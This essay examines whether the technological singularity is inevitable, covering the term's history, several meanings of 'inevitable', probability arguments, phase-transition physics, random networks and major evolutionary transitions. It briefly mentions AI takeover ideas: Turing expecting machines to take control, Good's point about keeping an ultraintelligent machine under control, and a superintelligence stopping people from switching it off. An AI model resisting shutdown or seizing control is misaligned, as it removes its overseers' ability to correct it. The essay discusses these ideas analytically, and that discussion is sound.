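# The singularity as an evolutionary phase transition: the claim that it is inevitable, and the danger of being too sure

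## What the singularity means, and what it means to call it inevitable

The technological singularity is a supposed future period, short by historical standards, in which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the human condition. Writers in mathematics, computer science, philosophy and science fiction have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Many who take it seriously call it possible or likely, but some call it inevitable. They often argue in evolutionary terms that matter gave rise to life, life to brains, and brains to technology, and that technology will give rise to whatever comes next as abruptly as water turns to steam once it is hot enough. The claim is hard to judge because its defenders mean different things by "singularity" and, less obviously, by "inevitable".

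### Where the word came from

People worried about machines surpassing their makers before computers existed. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, finds this worry in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled, and later predicted that by 2025 at the latest the course of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

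This use of the word "singularity" comes from a memorial that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam paraphrases the conversation in one sentence, which does not mention machine intelligence. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a function approaches no limit at an essential singularity, not even infinity, so its behaviour near that point does not determine a value there.

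The link to thinking machines has a separate history. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 opinion that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea into an argument in a 1965 paper (dated 1966 in some references), and Sandberg reproduces its core in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to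 tell them how to keep it under control.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) makes a fairly modest estimate, that it is "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The paper begins by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. That reads more like a plea to build it than a forecast of something bound to happen.

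Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to machines smarter than people. By his own account, included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase on a scientific panel in 1982, and a short piece in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote in *Omni*, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained, partly as a fiction writer, that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead any more, unless a nuclear war in between had kept the world simple enough to understand. Vinge later explained that while he and von Neumann both expected technology to make the future unknowable, his own reason was that "technology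 creates something that is smarter than human".

Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length for a NASA symposium in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In Fisher and Severini's judgement, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the most ambitious and influential case for calling a transformation of this kind inevitable, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He bases the date on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

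Heads of companies now use the vocabulary too. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk in February 2025 ("We are on the event horizon of the singularity") and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that June ("We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started"). An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which nothing returns, so the metaphor implies that the singularity is inevitable. Klainerman, a mathematician who studies the stability of real black holes, does not think AI has crossed any such line. He accepts AI's achievements, including the AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026, but denies that they amount to a process that keeps improving itself without people.

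### Nine senses, and then three

Sandberg's overview lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", which many writers mix:

- Accelerating change: technology, and with it the economy and society, grows exponentially or faster. Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- Self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as Good described.
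- Emergence of superintelligence: somebody creates an intelligence that exceeds the human kind, whatever the route.
- Prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or minds so far superhuman, that nobody can foresee what follows. Sandberg credits Vinge with this one.
- Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation. Posthuman or artificial intelligences might succeed humanity, for instance, or a new level of control might form over systems that used to be separate.
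- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis after which the old dynamics no longer apply.
- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it starts to slow down.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time. Few people, if any, believe this.

Sandberg reports that some critics would drop the word "singularity" altogether, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* still finds many overlapping definitions. People who call the singularity the next stage of evolution use the word in the phase-transition sense. In the rest of this report, "singularity" without a qualifier means a historically brief period in which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the human condition, and "superintelligence" means an intelligence far beyond the best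 human minds in nearly every field.

Interpreting the singularity as infinite progress does the most damage to discussion, because it lets critics dismiss the whole subject as physically absurd. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, answered this with the mathematical meaning, in which a singularity is a point where some regularity is lost and nothing has to become infinite.

A shift to a new form of organisation does not require acceleration. Sandberg shows this with a small model that he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence starts far below X and grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt. Observers are much more sensitive to differences near the human level than to differences far beneath it, so the intelligence they perceive behaves more like the exponential of Y. Machines seem to make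 no progress for a long time, then pass quickly through the narrow human range and beyond it. They come to lead the world although their rate of progress never changed. Proving or refuting accelerating change therefore does not settle whether there will be a singularity in this sense.

"Historically brief" also covers a wide range of durations. In 2005, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which could be over in less than 100 hours with no obvious warning. Both are abrupt on the scale of evolution, but only a soft takeoff would give people much time to respond.

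Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of transhumanism (the movement that wants people to outgrow human limits by means of technology), distinguished fewer kinds of singularity. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses three. The first is a wall, or horizon, past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some enthusiasts of the time put it at a particular date, often around 2035, but More pointed out that the horizon might recede as people approach it. The second is a takeover of progress by AI, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human-level AI leads straight to superintelligent AI, which speeds ahead of humans and leaves them no guaranteed place in what follows.

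The third is a surge, which More expected. Change becomes very fast but never infinite or discontinuous, and a "historically brief phase transition" carries people from the human condition to a posthuman one of agelessness, superintelligence and control over their own bodies and emotions. These changes need not arrive together; More thought it fairly likely that greatly extended lives would come before superintelligence.

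Kurzweil settled for the surge, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity, however steep it looks from an earlier point. He was less convinced by the wall, replying that enhanced minds would be able to follow changes that people today could not, so somebody would always understand what was going on. The two men thus expected much the same event but disagreed about whether it had to happen.

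### Five things "inevitable" can mean

More called the surge "a highly likely scenario" but added, "I do not see it as inevitable." He thought it would take hard work, determination and luck. Someone might destroy the species with biological weapons, or the culture might turn against change. He also listed a massive meteorite, more tentatively. He worried about "Passive Singularitarians" who would leave the work to others. Kurzweil answered that halting progress is "essentially impossible". He argued that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and that ethical or legal obstacles are like stones in a river that the water flows around.

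The disagreement over whether the singularity is inevitable involves at least five separate claims: that it will come whatever people choose, that it will come unless something prevents it, that it is very probable, that it will come by a certain date, and that it will turn out well. People switch between these claims without noticing.

Strong inevitability logically implies conditional inevitability, because an event that will come whatever people choose will also come unless governments halt it. But people who say "unless governments halt it" suggest that governments could, whereas Kurzweil's comparison to a river implies that they couldn't. Strong inevitability is also narrower than it sounds, since it concerns only human choice. Even if people couldn't stop the singularity, an asteroid still could, so one could hold the strong claim and still think the event is well short of certain.

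An event can be conditionally inevitable without being likely. Suppose that only a nuclear war could prevent the singularity, and that the chance of such a war coming first is 60 percent. Then "it will come unless there is a war" is true, but the chance that it will come is only 40 percent. Anyone making a conditional claim also needs to specify the obstacle, because "it will happen unless something prevents it" is true of any event.

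Saying that the singularity is highly probable does not tell us when it will happen. More would have been surprised if the century ended without one, but the only range he would commit to was 2020 to 2100, with a best guess around the middle. He trusted trends more than dates, and he thought most projections were too technical. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity showed up in the mid-1990s, because firms had to reorganise first. A forecaster can be right that an event will happen but wrong by decades about when, which is a large error for anyone making plans.

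A confident prediction of when the singularity will arrive doesn't imply that it will go well. In 1993 Vinge gave a 25-year window for it, and in the same paper he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, adding that it might not be the scariest. He compared the event to an avalanche, in that people might be unable to prevent it but still have some say in how it starts. Even Kurzweil, who has called the singularity "our destiny", agreed with More that technology can do harm as well as good and could go badly wrong on the way.

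### Who claims what

Fisher and Severini sort the debate over transformative AI into two camps. Transformationalists believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, is approaching and will remake society. Skeptics doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much certainty its members claim about the distant future. Strong transformationalists consider the outcome settled, while weak ones consider it likely.

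Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but reach different conclusions. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, sees an S-curve where Kurzweil sees an exponential. Strong skeptics think that nobody can make useful long-range forecasts, or that such forecasts shouldn't take priority over nearer questions. Fisher and Severini put the philosopher Margaret Boden in this group, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, and philosophers of mind such as John Searle, who argued that intelligence may need a biological basis. Klainerman, who doubts that human creativity reduces to algorithms, is closest to the philosophers of mind.

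Fisher and Severini name Vinge and Kurzweil as strong transformationalists. The label fits Kurzweil, who allowed for no serious obstacle in the exchange with More and called it conservative to expect that scientists would fully reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029. It fits Vinge only in part. His best-remembered sentence from 1993 is "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and his reason was that competition would defeat any ban. This is a strong claim of inevitability about human choice, but the "if" leaves open whether the singularity is possible. Vinge meant that doubt seriously, since a few lines earlier he had written "maybe it won't happen at all" and imagined a world in which engineers never automate the design of better hardware, performance levels off, and nothing ever "wakes up".

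Vinge discussed that possibility more in his later talks. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely scenario short of catastrophe. Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, is a lecture about an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. Vinge (2010) kept the original window of 2005 to 2030 and again called the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome". He claimed firmly that people could not stop the singularity, but thought it only probable that it would occur.

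More belongs with the weak transformationalists, and so does the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). By Fisher and Severini's account, he set two conditions for what he calls posthumanity: present trends in technology must continue indefinitely, and superintelligence must be technically feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) places posthumanity beside three other families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse and plateau. Calling the singularity "inevitable unless there is a catastrophe" leaves out the plateau, in which progress can level off without a catastrophe or a ban.

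Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak position partly repeats the case for inevitability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dropped Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves ran, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31 percent. If many of those experts had already absorbed the case for inevitability, their probabilities would partly reflect it, however cautious they looked. Fisher and Severini show only that this could have happened, but it is still a reason to ask where a probability comes from before treating it as the sober alternative.

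### Why several likely steps do not make a certainty

Fisher and Severini also say the strong transformationalist has to establish that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process will stay roughly constant over the long term, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. The strong transformationalist must be sure that all of these are true together, not just think each one likely.

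Calling the singularity inevitable is harder to justify than it feels, because several things must all happen. Suppose it requires five steps: no catastrophe ends research, human-level machine intelligence proves feasible, people build it, it leads to intelligence well above the human level, and this transforms human life within a historically brief period. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 59 percent, not much better than a coin toss. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, one needs to be about 99 percent sure of every step. The subject can be worth thinking about without such confidence, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* defends discussing a risk of such high impact even for people who put its probability very low.

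The calculation can also understate the probability, because it treats the five steps as the only route. Vinge named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He saw having several routes as a further reason for confidence. If each route had only a 40 percent chance and the four were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent.

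The four routes are not independent, however. Vinge says that all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Suppose each route still has a 40 percent chance of success, but that figure already includes a 30 percent chance that hardware stalls and blocks all three of those routes. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds then falls from 87 percent to about 79 percent. The routes also share later risks. Whichever one succeeds, the new intelligence must still transform human life quickly, and a catastrophe that ends research would block all four.

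The other trap is overlooking the words "on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened". If machines have reached the human level, research has evidently survived and is probably well funded, so the later steps are likelier than they look today. Judging each step from today's standpoint and multiplying the results therefore gives too low a figure. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Splitting the same forecast into twenty steps and giving each 90 percent produces a total of 12 percent, though nothing about the world has changed.

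## What would make the singularity a phase transition

People who see the singularity as a new stage of evolution often call it a phase transition, but they rarely define the term. In physics, a phase transition is a change in the organisation of a whole system that begins when some condition, called the control parameter, passes a critical value. Physicists measure the organisation with an order parameter, a quantity that is typically zero on one side of the critical value and above zero on the other.

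### Magnets and water

In a bar of iron, each atom behaves like a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, while heat knocks them out of line. The control parameter is temperature, and the order parameter is magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms point the same way. *Field-control, phase-transitions, and life's emergence* (2012) credits the physicist Lev Landau with the idea of measuring order like this. As the iron heats up, its magnetisation shrinks until, at a critical temperature of about 770 °C, it reaches zero and the bar stops being a magnet. Physicists call the transition continuous because the magnetisation does not jump.

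At sea-level pressure, water just below 100 °C is a liquid, and just above it is a gas that fills about 1,600 times the volume. Its density, which can serve as the order parameter, jumps at the boiling point. Boiling also takes energy, called latent heat, that doesn't raise the water's temperature. Turning a kilogram of water at 100 °C into steam takes more than five times as much energy as heating it from 0 to 100 °C. Physicists call abrupt transitions of this kind first-order.

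Both transitions set in at a definite temperature, but neither is defined by how long it takes. The duration depends on how fast the control parameter changes and how quickly the system responds. A lake can take weeks to freeze, and very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C because ice needs a speck of dust or a first crystal to grow on. A phase transition in human affairs could therefore last for centuries, so the claim that it would be brief by historical standards needs a separate argument.

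Phase transitions are often reversible. Steam condenses, and iron becomes magnetic again as it cools. Reversing a transition may be harder than causing it, since ice melts at 0 °C but pure water can stay liquid at −30 °C. The claim that nobody could undo the singularity therefore needs a separate argument, such as that a superintelligence would stop people from switching it off.

Whether there are warning signs depends on the kind of transition. Near a continuous transition, small disturbances have larger and longer-lasting effects, which an observer can detect in advance. An abrupt transition may have no such signs. Water loses only about 1 percent of its density between 80 and 99 °C, and an observer could not predict from that slow decline that it will boil at 100 °C.

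### A network that becomes one whole

Phase transitions also occur in systems that don't involve heat. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found one in random networks in 1960. If friendships form one at a time between randomly chosen pairs in a large group of people, the control parameter is c, the average number of friends per person. *Introduction to graphs* contrasts c with temperature and pressure, which drive transitions in physics. The order parameter is S, the share of people in the largest connected cluster, which is the largest group whose members are all linked through chains of friends.

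A short argument gives S. People are outside the giant cluster only if none of their friends is in it. Someone has c friends on average, and each of them is in the giant cluster with probability S, so in a large random network the chance that none of them is in it is e^(−cS). The share of people outside, 1 − S, must equal this chance, which gives

S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies the equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) uses a graph of the line y = S and the curve y = 1 − e^(−cS) to show when there is another solution. Both start at zero, and the curve starts with slope c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so it drops below the line and never meets it again. If c is greater than 1, the curve starts out above the line and must cross it later as it flattens. That crossing gives the size of the giant cluster, and the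 critical value of c is exactly 1.

| Average friends per person (c) | Share in the giant cluster (S) | Average size of a person's cluster, leaving out the giant one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

Suppose a million people form friendships at random. With 450,000 friendships, each person has 0.9 friends on average, since every friendship counts for two people, and even the largest cluster is a tiny fraction of the population. Another 100,000 friendships raise the average to 1.1, and the largest cluster then contains about 176,000 people. The later friendships form in the same way as the earlier ones, but they have a greater effect because the chance that a random friendship joins two particular clusters is proportional to the product of their sizes. Large clusters therefore merge with each other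 sooner than small ones do, and one soon outgrows the rest.

This changes how the network behaves as a whole. Below the threshold, a rumour that starts with one person dies out within a small group, however eagerly people pass it on. Above it, the rumour can reach a share of the population that stays the same even if the population is a thousand times larger. The transition is still continuous, since the giant cluster contains only about 2 percent of the people at c = 1.01.

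The table's last column shows the average cluster size, for which *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* gives the formula 1/(1 − c + cS). The average grows without limit as c approaches 1, while S, the share in the largest cluster, is still zero. Someone who tracked the average could therefore see the threshold coming, even though the share in the largest cluster would give no sign of it.

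The change can also go backwards. If c is 2 and half the people, chosen at random, drop out, those who remain have one friend each on average and the giant cluster falls apart. Vaccination works partly like this, by breaking the chains along which a disease spreads. In real networks, the effect depends heavily on who drops out. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes how Albert and colleagues removed nodes from maps of the Internet and of part of the Web. Random removals hardly lengthened the paths between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected few percent destroyed almost all communication.

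### What writers on the singularity mean by it

Calling the singularity a phase transition could mean three things. As a loose metaphor, the phrase means only that the change will be big and will affect everything. As a structural analogy, it means that history shares some feature of phase transitions, such as a threshold or a growing nucleus. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* draws this kind of analogy when it calls the singularity a threshold "similar to phase transitions". As a literal claim, the phrase means that there is a measurable control parameter with a critical value at which an order parameter changes.

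In April 2001, Molloy (2001) wrote of "an evolutionary phase transition" on the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists. Two weeks later the programmer Hal Finney (2001), in *Phase transitions and Singularities*, suggested that humanity might be going through a change like that from solid to liquid or from liquid to gas, into a state with many more degrees of freedom. The order parameter would be something like the range of things people can do and become. Finney named no control parameter or critical value, and called the comparison a "somewhat ill-fitting analogy".

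Finney's metaphor is loose, but he drew two structural ideas from it. The first is nucleation. Just as bubbles form at the bottom of a pan and grow until they break free, a small group might gain the knowledge needed to transcend human limits, draw others in and leave, and then another group would form. The second is based on water's critical point, which is not the same as a critical value. Above about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, liquid water and steam are no longer distinct. Raising the pressure, then raising the temperature, then lowering the pressure can therefore turn liquid into gas without boiling it.

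Finney imagined a "soft" singularity along this path, in which people change so gradually that they never notice a transition. If he is right, posthuman life could differ from human life as much as steam differs from water, with no threshold between them. But this path requires a second control parameter, like pressure for water, and Finney did not say what that would be in history.

Sandberg (2001) replied the next day with a structural analogy. He proposed two variables, a species' power over the external world and its power over its own form, and suggested that different combinations might be different phases. A technologically advanced but still fairly human civilisation, familiar from older science fiction, has a lot of the first kind of power and little of the second, while posthumans have a lot of both. A species could go through two singularities, one for each kind of power, though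 Sandberg thought this unlikely. He expected the transition to be quick because power over the world helps a species gain more power.

Sandberg's variables resemble the temperature and pressure on a phase diagram, but they are order parameters, because they describe the state of the species and nobody sets them from outside. In the mechanism he describes, the order parameter feeds back on itself. Such feedback can make change very fast without any critical value. To claim a literal phase transition, one would have to specify how much power a species must have before its power starts to grow in a qualitatively different way.

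Sandberg also asked about the "heats of transition". Some transitions might need a great deal of work, while others might proceed on their own. This matters for forecasts because a system can reach its critical value and stay there for a long time, with both phases side by side, while it absorbs latent heat. If the singularity required new power stations, factories and laws, the transition might still take decades after the world had passed the technical threshold.

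Subscribers disagreed most about nucleation. In a 1998 exchange on the same list, Dan Clemmensen had contrasted a "spike", started by one person or a handful and taking days or weeks, with the "swell" Sandberg expected, a broad change over perhaps a decade. Two days after Finney's message, Atkins (2001) quoted Sandberg as rejecting transitions to posthumanity "started by a tiny nucleus". Atkins answered that it hardly mattered whether a few people went first or everyone rose together, since the curve would be just as steep and the result much the same.

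Max More also expected a swell. The writer Damien Broderick replied that on a scale of thousands of years, a powerful swell is a dramatic spike (reproduced in Fehlinger 2001). Broderick is right about the graph, but his point counts against calling the swell a phase transition, because a curve that looks abrupt only when the time axis is compressed has no threshold. In the random network, by contrast, the critical value stays at 1 however the axes are drawn.

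The surge that More described the next year, his "historically brief phase transition", would need an order parameter that combines long life, intelligence and control over one's own mind. He did not expect these to arrive together, which suggests several transitions or none. He also mentioned a candidate control parameter with a critical value, writing that many advocates of the singularity saw computer power and control over individual atoms reaching critical thresholds around 2030. He accepted that computers would probably match the brain's hardware by then, but was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would immediately follow. To establish that a predicted threshold is a critical value, somebody would have to show that the system changes there.

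In his later overview, Sandberg uses "phase transition" to mean a shift to a new form of organisation, which describes only the order parameter. One example is Turchin's metasystem transition, the emergence of a new level of control, which Sandberg concedes is "undefined" without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. He also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study growth formulas that reach infinity at a finite date. They interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as in a phase transition, and not as a literal prediction. Similarly, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the date at which its formula reaches infinity to represent several kinds of event, including phase transitions, disasters and breakthroughs.

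In formulas like these, time serves as the control parameter and the critical value is a date. They assume that growth will follow the same formula until that date, which makes the transition look certain, since every date eventually arrives, whereas a temperature may never reach its critical value. The same mathematics can describe a disaster or a breakthrough equally well, so it doesn't show what kind of order would follow.

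The physicist Kirilyuk (2005), in *Towards Sustainable Future by Transition to the Next Level Civilisation*, tries hardest to show that the singularity is literally a phase transition. In his theory, a system of interacting parts switches at random between complete but mutually incompatible states, which he calls realisations. He defines a system's complexity as any quantity that rises with the number of realisations and is zero when there is only one, such as a constant times the logarithm of that number. He holds that every system has a hidden stock of complexity that unfolds in steps, and he calls a large enough step a "generalised phase transition". Kirilyuk says civilisation is very close to such a step and that others often call it the singularity.

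Kirilyuk's order parameter would be the unfolded complexity. His nearest equivalent to a critical value is the "moment of truth", when the pace of unfolding is increasing fastest and the jump becomes irreversible. But this is a point on a curve over time, and finding it would mean measuring civilisation's complexity. Kirilyuk instead judges where civilisation stands from its "observed features", above all the many supposed "ends" (of history, science, art and religion) that writers had announced. One can dispute that reading of modern culture without looking at his equations. He calls the jump "inevitable", but he also describes a "death branch" of destruction and says that each outcome has its own probability, so in his account it is inevitable only that one of the two will happen.

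*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (2025) proposes more concrete control parameters: computational efficiency, network connectivity, and feedback in knowledge acquisition. Researchers could measure at least the first two. To make the claim literal, they would have to find the value at which the organisation of intelligence changes, just as the graph's structure changes at c = 1. The paper also treats every phase transition as discontinuous and gives the onset of superconductivity as an example, though that transition is normally continuous without a magnetic field. This matters for preparation because continuous transitions are more likely to give warning. Models of AI that improves AI have a more promising literal threshold, a feedback exponent r whose critical value is 1.

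### Why a threshold does not make the crossing certain

Finding a control parameter, a critical value and an order parameter for the singularity would establish a conditional claim, that the world will reorganise if the control parameter passes the critical value. In the random network, for example, a very large network with c well above 1 almost certainly has a giant cluster. But the equation can't be used to predict whether people will make enough friends for c to pass 1. If c rises for years and then levels off at 0.95, no giant cluster forms, even if c had seemed bound to pass 1.

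Sometimes the critical value is out of reach. Most liquids freeze if they get cold enough, but at ordinary pressure helium stays liquid all the way down to absolute zero. It freezes only under about 25 times atmospheric pressure. Seeing many other liquids freeze would therefore not justify calling freezing inevitable. Likewise, limited hardware or energy, or the difficulty of research, may keep the control parameter for a singularity from reaching its critical value, and we cannot tell from a long record of steady increase where any such limits lie.

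People can also change the control parameter, as health authorities do when they vaccinate. Whether they could do the same to the growth of AI depends on politics and competition, which a phase diagram doesn't represent. Strong inevitability needs the further premise that the control parameter will pass the critical value whatever people choose.

Some systems seem to bring themselves to their critical value. The standard example is a sandpile. As grains fall on it one at a time, it steepens until some topple, though nobody has set the slope. *Field-control, phase-transitions, and life's emergence* describes a proposed explanation in which the density of grains is the control parameter, the share of places about to topple is the order parameter, and the link between the two draws the density towards its critical value. An advocate of inevitability could argue that technology works the same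 way, because every advance creates the conditions for the next.

The sandpile supports only part of this argument. Somebody has to keep dropping grains, and research likewise depends on continued funding. Avalanches also reduce the slope, so the pile stays near its critical value, with slides of every size, and never settles into a new phase. For the world to pass through a singularity, the feedback would have to continue past the threshold and be stronger than the opposing effects of any crisis it caused.

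## The singularity as the next major step in evolution

Writers who argue that the world will cross the threshold to a singularity often appeal to the history of life. Small units have joined into larger wholes several times, and each whole later became a building block for something larger still. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. On this view, the singularity is the next event in the series, and its building blocks are people, machines or both.

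### Four versions of the pattern

In a 1995 book and paper, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the best-known scientific account of evolution's major steps, which they called major transitions. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noted that units that could replicate independently before a transition can often replicate only as parts of a larger unit after it.

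| Transition | Units before | Whole afterwards | What the units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | Genes that copied themselves separately | A string of genes that the cell copies together | Separate copying |
| Complex cells | Two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium | A cell with a nucleus and mitochondria | The bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes |
| Multicellular bodies | Single cells | Animals, plants and fungi | Most cells leave no descendants outside the body |
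| Insect colonies | Insects that each raised their own young | A colony with a queen | Workers rarely or never breed |
| Language | Members of primate groups | Human societies | Nothing comparable, since people still have their own children |

Language is on the list because it was a new way of passing on information, although nobody lost the ability to reproduce. Many biologists now count only transitions that produce a new kind of evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on the whole and not only on its parts. Whether the singularity would qualify depends heavily on the definition, because almost any powerful new information technology could meet the original, broader one, but very few things could meet the strict one.

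A new whole lasts only if something keeps its parts from competing with each other. A cell that divides as fast as it can leaves more copies of itself in the short run even if the body dies, as in cancer. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists mechanisms that align the parts' interests, including bottlenecks and policing. A human body passes through a bottleneck when it grows from one fertilised egg, so all its cells start with the same genes and gain little by competing. Honeybee workers police each other by eating eggs that other workers lay. According to *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), the parts also tend to become simpler over time.

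Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, used control as his criterion. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), a metasystem transition occurs when several copies of a system, perhaps with variations, come together and a new mechanism emerges that controls them. The result is a system one level up, which can become part of something larger. Turchin applied this to the history of behaviour. Control of position is movement, control of movement is irritability (the capacity to respond to a stimulus), and control of irritability is the simple reflex. Control of reflexes is learning by association, control of association is human thought, and control of thought is culture.

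Under Turchin's definition, a metasystem transition can occur even if the parts continue to reproduce. An army counts because it has a command structure above its soldiers, though the soldiers have children of their own. AI could count in the same way if it came to coordinate factories, laboratories and power stations. But if armies and governments already count, metasystem transitions are common, and most of them do not transform the human condition.

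Kurzweil's version, in *The Singularity Is Near*, has six epochs, distinguished mostly by where information resides. In the first epoch it is in the structure of atoms and molecules, in the second in DNA, in the third in the patterns of brains, and in the fourth in the designs of technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, so the last two epochs are predictions rather than descriptions of the past.

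In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Zeki Doruk Erden proposes a mechanism by which evolution could accelerate. Evolution usually reuses working components, such as the basic machinery of cells, in new combinations, and inventors do the same with existing technology. Each success adds a component for later combinations, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 45 different pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. Erden concludes that a singularity would continue an acceleration that began with life.

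However, most combinations are useless, and somebody has to find the good ones. Once there are far more pairs than anyone can test, progress is limited by the capacity for testing, and adding components no longer speeds it up. Erden expects AI to raise that limit, since it could draw on knowledge from every field and would never have to train a new generation of experts from scratch. He did not think the AI of early 2025 could do this, mainly because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn a new task. Evolutionary theory can't be used to determine whether that is still a barrier, which is a question for AI research.

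### The argument, and how far it reaches

Together these accounts suggest an argument for inevitability:

1. Evolution has repeatedly produced new levels of organisation.
2. Technology continues the evolutionary process.
3. The conditions for another new level are now present.
4. Therefore a new level will emerge.

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not establish that a singularity will happen, because a new level need not be more intelligent than the old one. The merger that produced complex cells involved no intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry as warning that AI capable of evolving could be dangerous "long before" it reached the human level. Conversely, a laboratory could build a single superintelligent machine that never reproduced and was not part of any larger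 individual. That would probably bring about a singularity without a transition in Szathmáry's sense.

The argument also leaves open how fast the next transition would happen. *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021) notes that major transitions in nature happen rarely and "over vast time scales". A new level that took 50,000 years to form would confirm the argument's conclusion but would not be a singularity.

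### Does the past record support another step?

Evolution has produced new levels of organisation without having them as a goal. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in present conditions, which is often something simpler. Tapeworms, for instance, have lost their gut. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complex organisms could arise without any drive towards complexity, because life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could go far only towards greater complexity.

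Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side. Each step is equally likely to take him towards the wall or away from it, and he can't pass through it. His average distance from the wall is about 8 steps after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000, although he never prefers one direction. The most likely place to find him is still near the wall. This matches the living world fairly well, since most organisms are still single cells. Bacteria live in nearly every habitat on Earth, including the human body, which contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones.

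An advocate can reply that only one lineage has to take the next step. Most ape species never developed agriculture, but one did, and it changed the planet for the rest. So the success of bacteria does not refute the prediction that another step will come, though it shows that a lineage can thrive for billions of years without taking one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that life is inherently bound to become more complex.

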